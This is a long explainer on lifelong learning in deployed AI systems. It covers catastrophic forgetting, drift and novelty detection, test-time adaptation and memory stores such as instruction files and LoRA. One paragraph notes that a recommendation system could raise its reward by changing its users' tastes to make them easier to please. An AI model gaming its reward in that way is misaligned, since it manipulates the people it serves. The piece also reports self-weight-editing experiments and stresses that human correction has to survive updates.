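# Lifelong learning in deployed AI systems: keeping human correction, common sense and reliable uncertainty as the system changes

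## What it means for a deployed AI system to keep learning

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is learning from a sequence of data or tasks over time rather than once from a fixed collection. People and animals do this naturally, but most AI systems do little of it. Typically, a company trains a model, releases it, and releases another some months later. Some systems also change between releases, because their developer retrains them on new data or because they keep notes that affect what they do later. Each change can teach the system something, but it can also make the system worse at things it already did well, including things nobody thought to check.

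### Weights, training and freezing

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which is a huge set of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs become useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

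Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, divide the training of an LLM into stages. In pre-training the model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The result can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data, then uses pairs of instructions and good answers. In a last stage, alignment, the developer adjusts the weights again so that the outputs match what human raters prefer.

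After that the developer freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. Claude seems to remember people because, as Transformer explains, the software keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model consults much as it would an attached file.

When a model is frozen, test results from before release still describe the version people use, and hostile users can't retrain it by talking to it. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model. But a frozen model's knowledge becomes outdated, and full retraining is too expensive to repeat every time the world changes. Some developers update their models between major releases. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has trained its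 Composer model on data from live use, with updates as often as every five hours.

### What can change after release

A deployed system is a continual learner if it receives persistent updates, meaning changes to its weights, stored memory, instructions or tools that affect later sessions. This is more or less a yes-or-no test, but how well a system learns varies with how much it gains from each experience and how little it loses in the process.

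An LLM agent (a model connected to software that lets it take actions) has several parts that can carry such an update:

- The weights, through further training.
- The context window, which is the text the model has in front of it while it works. The software normally clears this when a session ends, so it counts only where a session runs on for a very long time or a summary carries over into the next one.
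- Memory banks: notes, past conversations or files that the software retrieves when they look relevant. A file of standing instructions for a coding agent belongs here.
- The surrounding software, often called the scaffold, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its answers.
- Tools, for instance a small program that an agent writes for one job and saves for the next.

Either a human or the agent can make any of these changes, but some changes preserve a lesson better than others. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes working out an optimization with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reversed it after the software compressed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change. Designers have to choose which part of the system stores each lesson, and that choice has its own literature,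 but the best-known difficulty concerns the weights.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. It can happen even in a network with one weight.

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its output is $w$. The correct output is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, so the errors are $L_A=(w-1)^2$ and $L_B=(w+1)^2$. Training on A brings $w$ to 1 and the error on A to 0. The network is then trained on B alone. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes $w$ in whichever direction lowers the current error. With a step size of 0.1, each step cuts the remaining distance to −1 by a fifth. After ten steps, $w$ is about −0.79 and the error on A has risen to about 3.2. As $w$ approaches −1, the error on A approaches 4. Every step correctly lowered the error on B, but B's data contained nothing about A.

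Training on both tasks at once would have settled at $w=0$, with an error of 1 on each. This joint solution is the usual yardstick. Chen and colleagues write the goal of continual learning as minimizing the summed error over all tasks $1,\dots,T$,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network and $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the data of task $t$. The difficulty is that the tasks arrive one after another.

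Real networks have billions of weights, which helps more than one might expect. We can add to the toy network a second weight $v$ and a signal $c$ that is +1 for task A and −1 for task B, so that the output is $w+cv$. If both weights start at 0, training on A takes $(w,v)$ to (0.5, 0.5). Training on B then takes them to (0, 1), where the output is correct on both tasks. The network has forgotten nothing because the two tasks push the weights in directions at right angles to each other.

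How much a system forgets depends on whether its tasks compete for the same weights, as well as on how much they conflict. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer in Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that forgetting appeared to be worst when tasks were moderately similar and didn't keep growing as they became less alike.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition facts involving one, then the facts involving two, and the network lost the first set. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, recounts what followed. The result was a problem for researchers who used networks as models of the mind, since people are taught in sequence at school. It helped motivate a theory that the brain's hippocampus stores new experiences quickly so that the cortex can absorb them slowly, mixed in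 with others. Engineers borrowed the idea as replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into new training. Storing every old example looked impractical as tasks multiplied, so researchers tried many other methods to protect the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.

Much of that research used small networks, and Lampinen thinks this led the field to concentrate on the wrong problem. Larger pre-trained models forget less, and apparent forgetting is often shallow, since retraining only the output layers restores the old skill. He also points out that developers train LLMs in a series of very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the last. According to an explainer in Transformer, however, forgetting is as inevitable in modern LLMs as it ever was, and there is some evidence that larger models may forget more.

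Lampinen's argument seems stronger for training that a developer controls. But there the developer picks the data, smooths the transitions and tests the result before anyone uses it. A system that learns from whatever its users do gets none of this by default, so the success of staged training is only weak evidence about how such a system will fare. Theory does not settle the matter yet either. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, offer a mathematical account for deep, wide networks, and begin by observing that theoretical insight into when and why continual learning fails is lacking.

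### Stability against plasticity

Freezing a network prevents it from forgetting, but also from learning anything new. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability is the retention of what a network has learned and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the name to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

The one-weight network makes the trade visible. While training on B, add a penalty $\lambda(w-1)^2$ for moving away from the old solution. The weight now settles at

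$$w=\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda+1}.$$

With $\lambda=0$ the network forgets A entirely. With $\lambda=9$ it stops at 0.8, which keeps A nearly intact but leaves B almost unlearned. Learning B while keeping A requires extra capacity, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of this dilemma and loss of plasticity at the other. That picture is a bit too tidy. Plasticity can also decline by itself over long training, and a network can then be bad at keeping old skills and bad at acquiring new ones. (The methods against both troubles need a section to themselves.)

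A system may not need to keep everything it has learned. If task A was last year's tax rules, moving the weight to −1 is right and the compromise at 0 is an error. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) challenges the field's often unstated assumption that a lifelong learner should approximate the joint solution and retain all it has learned. If a system is to discard what is obsolete, a person or a rule has to determine what that is.

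### What has to survive an update

Researchers usually judge the harm of an update by how much it damages the system's old skills. People also rely on qualities of a deployed system that are harder to detect with a skills test.

People correct a deployed system by stepping in, or by rating or editing its answers, and the system uses this to change its behaviour. These corrections have to last through later updates, and the system has to remain corrigible, which means disposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Corrigibility can't mean obeying everyone. Transformer notes that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

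Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes, such as the knowledge that a dropped glass breaks or that a full cup spills if it tilts. People assume such things and seldom state them, so new training data about, say, insurance claims will contain few examples of them. A network trained on that data can therefore forget common sense, just as it can forget an earlier task while learning a new one. This loss can go unnoticed for a long time because few people write tests for common sense.

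The system also estimates its own uncertainty, which has two sources. One is lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more data can reduce. The other is chance in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce. For example, one coin is known to be fair, and another has a bias that could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. For both coins, the right forecast for the next toss is 50% heads, and the variance of the outcome (heads as 1, tails as 0) is 1/4. All of the fair coin's variance is due to chance. For the other coin, 1/6 is due to chance and 1/12 to not knowing the bias, so a few practice tosses before betting help only with that coin. A system that learns needs this distinction to predict when asking would help. It also needs to be calibrated, which means its stated confidence should match how often it is right. An update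 can make calibration worse even when it improves accuracy.

These properties depend on one another. Suppose a household robot grips a thin porcelain cup too hard, and its owner says, once, "Careful, that one's fragile." The robot can't tell from those words alone which other objects the lesson applies to. If it applies the lesson only to that cup, it will crack the next one, and if it applies the lesson to everything it lifts, it will hold a full saucepan too loosely and drop it. It needs common sense about materials to work out that the lesson covers wine glasses and eggs but not steel mugs.

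Next week the robot meets a white cup that might be porcelain or plastic. A quick question to the owner would fill this gap in its knowledge, but the robot will only ask if its confidence is suitably low. If it is overconfident, the owner gets no chance to correct it until something breaks. If a cup with a hidden crack breaks under a good grip, the robot should attribute that mostly to chance and leave its grip unchanged. A routine update might later teach the robot to load a new dishwasher but also erode its sense of what is fragile. The owner's correction may then still be in memory, word for word, but the robot would no longer know what it applies to.

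### How much it matters, and how hard it is

Patel's June 2025 essay made continual learning a public controversy. He called its absence "a huge huge problem" and argued that human workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Users of an LLM can only rewrite its instructions, which he compared to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who must play the piece without practice. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a human does.

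Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agreed that continual learning is important, according to Transformer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". SSI plans to use continual learning in its own model, and one chapter of the episode is titled "SSI’s model will learn from deployment".

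People at Anthropic were more optimistic about solving continual learning. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in the summer of 2025 that there was "some evidence" that it is not as difficult as it seems. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others doubted that continual learning mattered so much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought LLMs would have a transformational impact even without continual learning.

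Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. But a company that is unsure would sensibly pay for both these environments and research into learning on the job, and skills that sell this year are worth having in any case. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm from his own group. This claim should be treated with caution until others confirm it on large models.

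In late November 2026, Douglas's prediction had about a month left to run. Whether it has come true depends in large part on what counts as continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats the problem as managing context, which means giving a model the right notes and documents while its weights stay fixed. By that standard there has been progress. But in May, Lampinen still found no universal recipe for carrying what a model learns in one context beyond it, and saw the largest remaining gap in cumulative learning, where each task makes the next one easier.

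Public results on changing a model's weights are more modest. In November, Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that fine-tunes models on synthetic articles and questions about invented future events. It raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on such events to 73.67%, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. It also trains the model to decline to answer when information is missing. The developers have not tested it as a system for continuous updating.

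The same month, a preprint described a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a best gain of 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes a related experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a fault in a far smaller model by changing its weights. The article quotes an outside researcher, Fazl Barez, who suspects that Astra had learned the technique from earlier human experiments.

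None of this meets Patel's standard of a system that learns a job over six months as a new employee would. That conclusion is provisional, because companies may have more running than they have published. Patel also expected "a broken early version of continual learning" to reach the public well before a full version, and agents that rely on their own notes fit that description fairly well.

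## Detecting change and deciding whether to update

A deployed model can get worse even if its weights don't change, because the data it receives can stop resembling its training data. Any such difference is called distribution shift. Many shifts are harmless, and some harmful ones need a fix other than an update, so an operator has to find out what kind of shift has occurred.

### What can shift

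A hospital model might, for example, estimate whether a patient has a certain lung disease (the outcome $y$) from an X-ray and the patient's record (the input $x$).

- In covariate shift, the inputs $P(x)$ change but the relation $P(y\mid x)$ does not. The hospital opens a clinic for older people, so the model meets more old lungs, but a patient with a given X-ray and record is as likely to be ill as before.
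- In label shift, the frequency of outcomes $P(y)$ changes, while each outcome still produces the same kind of input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms point to the disease more strongly because more people have it.
- In concept shift, the relation $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. After 2020, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia might be COVID-19. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

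Label shift can be corrected without changing the model's weights. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new frequencies are known. With two outcomes, one multiplies the model's odds by the new odds in the population and divides by the old. Suppose 10% of patients had a disease in the training data and 40% have it now. The odds have gone from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6. A patient to whom the model gives a 30% chance (odds of 3/7) now has odds of 18/7, or a 72% chance. Concept shift has no such formula, since nobody knows in advance how the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

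Operators mostly watch the inputs because these are available immediately, while outcomes arrive late or never. This misses any concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. It also raises false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), which concerns filters for toxic comments, points out that inputs and predictions can drift with no loss of performance.

The data can also be wrong. If the recorded ages of a company's customers suddenly drop, the company may have attracted younger people, or a software fault may be filling empty fields with zeros. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model is doing now and how much a repair would help. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved both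 estimates. The distinction matters because retraining on faulty records would teach the model the fault.

### A drift detector step by step

When outcomes do come back quickly, an operator can watch the error rate directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is an early and simple way to do it. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the idea that a learner's error rate should fall while the world stays the same, so a significant rise suggests a change. The procedure goes like this:

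1. After case $i$, compute the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. Whenever $p_i+s_i$ reaches a new low, store the two values as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. If $p_i+s_i$ rises to $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. If it rises to $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$, declare drift and train a new model on the saved cases alone. If the error falls back before that, treat the warning as a false alarm.

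Suppose a model has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 cases, its best record so far. Then $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $s_{\min}$ is about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. If the model then starts getting 30% of cases wrong, it reaches the warning level after about 50 more cases and the drift level after about 105. The new model has only the 55 or so cases between the two to learn from. Detection also slows as a system ages. After 10,000 stable cases, the same jump would take about 310 cases to detect, because the running average still includes all the old successes.

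Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data with known changes. In one set, where the rule for classifying objects changed abruptly, a neural network ended with an error of 35.1% without the detector and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, the simplest learner tested, gained little or nothing on most sets. On real records from an Australian electricity market, a model that used DDM to choose its training data got 10.4% of the last day's price movements wrong, against 18.7% for one trained on all the data. The 10.4% matched the lowest error they could find by using that day's actual price movements to search for the best stretch of training data.

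*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that keeps a window of recent data and adjusts the window's length according to how fast the data is changing. Users therefore don't have to guess the rate of change, and the method has mathematical bounds on false alarms and missed changes.

Neither method helps much when a bank finds out about a bad loan two years later. More recent work tries to identify which shifts are harmful when labels (the correct answers) are late or missing. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement among versions of a model. If versions that all fit the training data disagree on new inputs, the training data probably don't determine the answer for those inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*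 (2026) uses a statistical test meant to raise an alarm only if the model's expected error has risen too far above its normal level, and it limits the chance of a false alarm.

These methods improve on watching the inputs, but detecting a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged still requires some labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that none of the detection methods of 2024 and 2025 connects an alarm to a procedure for responding to it.

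### Inputs of an unknown kind

Drift detectors monitor a whole stream of inputs, but a single input can also be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a disposable vape with a lithium battery might come down the belt at a recycling plant where a model sorts glass, paper, metal and plastic. An ordinary classifier divides all of its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it may well label the vape as plastic with high confidence.

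A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each item for strangeness and rejects those above a threshold. The score can be based on low confidence in every known class, or on distance from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Confidence takes almost no computation, but it fails when the model assigns high confidence to the vape being plastic.

In open-world recognition, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult defined as a problem in 2015, the system goes on to learn from the items it rejects. It sets unknown items aside, a person labels them, and the system then learns "vape" as a fifth class while keeping the other four. Mistakes in rejection therefore affect what it learns. If the system classifies vapes as plastic, nobody labels them. If it fills the reject bin with wet cardboard, the person spends the day labeling that.

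In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which widened the problem to include new rules as well as new objects. Researchers changed games such as Monopoly without telling the AI player, then tested whether it detected the change and how well it recovered. A new rule is harder to handle than a new class of object because the pieces all look familiar, so a detector that checks only appearances misses the change.

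### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 on the belt is new in kind. The detector flags 95% of new items (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are new, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar items. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+4995}\approx 1.9\%.$$

On a test set where half the items were new, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a published score may be a poor guide to how well it works on a real belt.

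A reviewer has to open about 54 alarms to find each real one. At a minute per alarm, the alarms from 100,000 items take 85 hours to review, and someone who has dismissed fifty false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. A more sensitive detector barely helps, since catching all 100 new items would only raise the share of alarms that are real to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A second detector that rechecks the flagged items, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, would leave about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones. The gain would be smaller in practice because both detectors will probably flag the same odd-looking cardboard by mistake.

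Counting alarms can reveal a change even when no single alarm is trustworthy. Among 10,000 familiar items, we expect 500 false alarms, give or take about 22. If vapes become 1% of the waste, the count rises to around 590, which is hard to explain by chance. Reviewers can then search a sample of that day's alarms for a common cause. They also need to check some unflagged items to find vapes the detector missed.

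By the same arithmetic, learning automatically from flagged items would be risky. If the system treated each one as an example of something new, about 98% of those examples would be wrong.

### Adapting without labels

Some methods skip the person and let a model adjust itself to whatever it meets. Researchers call this test-time adaptation and have studied it mostly in image classifiers. The best-known method, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, reduces the entropy of the model's own predictions,

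$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy measures indecision. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction 0.33.

For each batch of pictures, Tent first rescales the signals inside the network using that batch's average and spread instead of the training data's. This undoes some of the effect of changes such as fog. Tent then takes one training step towards lower entropy, changing only a scale and an offset for each internal channel, which together make up less than 1% of the model's weights.

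Confident predictions are right more often than unconfident ones, so making a model more confident can also make it more accurate. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the rescaling alone. But making a model more confident doesn't help when most of its predictions are wrong. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised that error to 79.8%.

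Tent's objective doesn't depend on the correct answer. A model that called every picture a dog with complete certainty would have zero entropy, the lowest possible. Wang and colleagues knew that optimizing on a single picture allows this kind of trivial solution, so they optimized over whole batches to prevent it. This isn't enough over a long stream, because a confident mistake changes the weights so that similar mistakes become more confident, and these drive the next change. Eventually the model assigns everything to a few classes, which researchers call collapse.

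Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed how common this is. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. All but one of the leading methods, including methods designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. The exception, EATA, also fell behind on a different type of network. On the easiest streams, the unadapted model classified 34.1% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for Tent.

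The paper's own method, RDumb, adapts in much the same way but restores the original weights after every 1,000 steps. It reached 49.3% on those streams and had the best average over all the tests. This was embarrassing for the field, since apparently nobody had tried such regular resets before.

The finding has held up fairly well, with some improvements. A popular safeguard uses two copies of the model: a student that adapts, and a teacher whose predictions guide the student and whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) found that this only delays collapse. At the usual setting, each step averages 99.9% of the teacher's weights with 0.1% of the student's, so the original model's share falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000.

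Freezing the teacher mostly solves the problem. On ImageNet-C repeated twenty times, one simple version scored 31.3% with a frozen teacher and 7.9% with a moving one, while the unadapted model scored 18.0%. But a frozen teacher also limits a student that is adapting well, and one method dropped from 52.8% to 35.4% when its teacher was frozen. With batches of 64 images, RDumb still had the best average of all the methods compared, but a frozen-teacher method beat it when the batches had 10 images.

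Resetting on a fixed timetable is crude. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead resets a model when its predictions concentrate on a few classes more than usual, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. On the hardest streams this method scored 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets added to the same base method. When the length of each disturbance was unpredictable, periodic resets did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%). Even unnecessary resets improved accuracy, so false alarms do far less harm here than when a human reviewer has to handle them.

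A system with 22% accuracy still gets nearly four in five pictures wrong and should probably stop answering. The results also cover only artificially damaged images, not language models or robots. A reset erases everything the affected weights have learned since the saved version, including people's corrections, unless the operator keeps those somewhere else.

### Should a deployed system keep learning?

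Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the case for continued learning in systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards for the results of one's actions. They give four reasons why the world a system faces won't stay still:

- The system's own actions change it. When the ride company Lyft sends a driver across town, fewer drivers are left for the next customer nearby.
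- The surroundings change by themselves, through seasons, new regulations or a robot's worn joints.
- People change their minds about what the system should do.
- Situations come up that no finite period of training could have included.

Their claim applies only to what they call measurable deployment, where the system can't realistically find a perfect strategy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. This excludes a checkers program that has solved the game, since it has nothing left to learn. Where both conditions hold, they argue, a frozen system discards information about its own mistakes and gets worse until someone retrains it.

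Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type, releases a new version and collects data on it every 1.5 to 2 hours. It ended up showing 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's matching system, which learns from completed rides, brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These results are impressive, but they don't separate the effect of continual learning from the effect of having a better model. Acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of Cursor Tab's quality, because the system trains on acceptance and programmers can accept code that turns out to be bad.

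The case for a frozen system is that its developer can test it thoroughly, list the ways it fails and keep relying on that list. Behdin and colleagues reply that the list goes out of date as the world changes, and that a fixed system must then either degrade or wait for human intervention, both of which carry risks. That's true, but degradation is easier to manage in a frozen model because the operator can compare the model with its own earlier results. A model that updates itself can perform worse than the frozen one, as most of the test-time methods did, and an operator without labels may not find out for some time. Systems that can do serious harm are often meant to wait for a person.

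Two of the four reasons also count partly against learning without supervision. If people change the goal, someone has to change the reward, because the old reward will keep training the old behaviour. And if a recommendation system can change its users' tastes, it can raise its reward by making them easier to please, a problem that more learning makes worse.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning and object mainly to people deciding when it happens. They also advise operators to validate continuously and keep a fallback version ready, which would give defenders of frozen systems much of what they want. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) says that a single continual learning algorithm is unlikely to do well in every environment. Fast updates seem reasonable for code suggestions,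 where feedback comes in seconds and a bad suggestion does little harm, but they are much harder to defend for the hospital model, whose errors may take months to show.

### After an alarm

Operators should often ignore an alarm. In the recycling plant, about 2% of alarms are real, so checking one is worth it only if missing a new item would cost more than about 54 times as much as the check. Missing a lithium battery would cost that much because it could set fire to the building, but missing an unusual yoghurt pot would not.

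The system can also abstain, which here means sending the item to a separate bin without naming it. This is quick and requires no theory of what went wrong, but a system that abstains on everything difficult leaves that work to someone else. Asking a person settles the case and produces a label that the system can learn from later. Since people's time is limited, the system should first ask about gaps in its knowledge.

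When the alarm concerns a whole stream, it is usually sensible to collect more data next. The hospital could have doctors label a random sample of recent X-rays, including ones the model was sure about. The labels can reveal a concept shift that no input monitor would find. Checking the raw records may also reveal a broken scanner or an empty field.

An update makes sense once the operator has good reason to think the change is real, lasting and harmful, and has enough labelled cases for the model to learn from. A small update may be enough. If the disease has only become more common, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without changing its weights. If the X-ray pattern now means a different disease, the model has to learn the new meaning, and someone should check that it can still recognize the old one.

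## Choosing where the system stores what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* is a benchmark for LLM agents, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes a single learning update as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for everything the system keeps outside them, $e$ for the new experience and $U$ for the rule that turns experience into changes. An update can change $s$, $\theta$ or both. The table below compares six places to keep a lesson, three outside the weights and three inside.

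| Store | How the system writes and reads it | How much it holds | How well lessons generalise | Can a person read it? | Removing one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Text arrives during the session and the model reads it directly | One window, at most about a million tokens in many models | Often well, while the text is present | Yes | Happens when the session ends |
| Text memory or instruction file | A person or the model edits a file, which the software loads into the context | A share of the window | Well, if the model notices that a note applies | Yes | Delete the line |
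| External database | The software saves documents, then searches them and pastes in the best matches | Almost unlimited, but the model sees a few pages at a time | Poorly when the search misses | Yes, in pieces | Delete the record |
| Add-on module (LoRA) | Training sets a small group of extra weights that act on every input | Limited by the module's size | Can change habits, including unrelated ones | No | Hard, though removing the whole module is easy |
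| Sparse set of weights | Training changes a few slots in a large table, and the model looks up matching slots | A great deal | Tested mainly on reworded questions about facts | No, but one can list the changed slots | Restore the old slots, if no later lesson used them |
| All weights | Training changes everything, and every input passes through the result | The most | Potentially the furthest, for good or ill | No | Restore an older version and lose everything since |

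### What products use

Most products store what they learn as text. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists the usual forms. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, much as a new employee reads an onboarding document. "Skills" are folders of instructions that an agent opens only when a task needs them. When a session outgrows the context window, the software replaces it with a summary of a few thousand tokens.

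Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets a model create, read, update and delete files that last across conversations. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, uses its own versions of such methods because the companies have not released theirs.

According to the essay, no frontier model yet learns from use by updating its weights. Cursor's Composer is a different case because its developer runs the training.

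### Text memory and context collapse

A text memory needs editing, and the model usually does it. The obvious method is to show the model all its notes after each task, along with what just happened, and ask for a new version.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran an earlier method of this kind, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes. They call this context collapse. It's a single case, but it shows that a system can forget catastrophically while its weights stay frozen.

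A milder problem is brevity bias. Models that repeatedly revise a prompt tend to drop the details that made it useful and end up with something short and generic, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

The remedy in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) is to keep the notes as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled. An update goes like this:

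1. The model attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A second call to the model (the Reflector) studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call (the Curator) turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the list. From time to time it also removes items that mean nearly the same thing.

No step rewrites the whole list, so one bad step can't erase it. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector was given correct answers during a training phase, and to 57.2% when it wasn't. When both methods learned during the test, without correct answers, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%.

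The agent could manage without correct answers because a crash showed that its code had failed, but labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal. On that task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it learned from correct answers during the test, and lowered it to 67.3% when it had none. Test-time adaptation can lower accuracy in the same way, but with ACE a person can find the bad notes and delete them.

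Long notes also cost money, because the model has to process them for every task. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that caching let the server reuse its earlier work on 91.8% of input tokens, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

A follow-up, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), lets a model revise both its notes and the procedure for writing them. It reports reaching higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the longest would fill roughly 200 pages. A person could read 200 pages, but probably nobody will do so after every update.

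### LoRA

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Much of a neural network consists of large grids of weights (matrices), each of which turns a list of numbers $x$ into another list $Wx$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

Suppose $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If $A$ has 32 rows and $B$ has 32 columns, training changes only the 131,072 weights in $A$ and $B$, about 3% as many as in $W$. The rank, 32 here, is the maximum number of independent directions in which the module can change the output.

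The operator can restore the original model exactly by removing the module. But lessons stored in the same module share the same parameters, so there is no simple way to remove just one.

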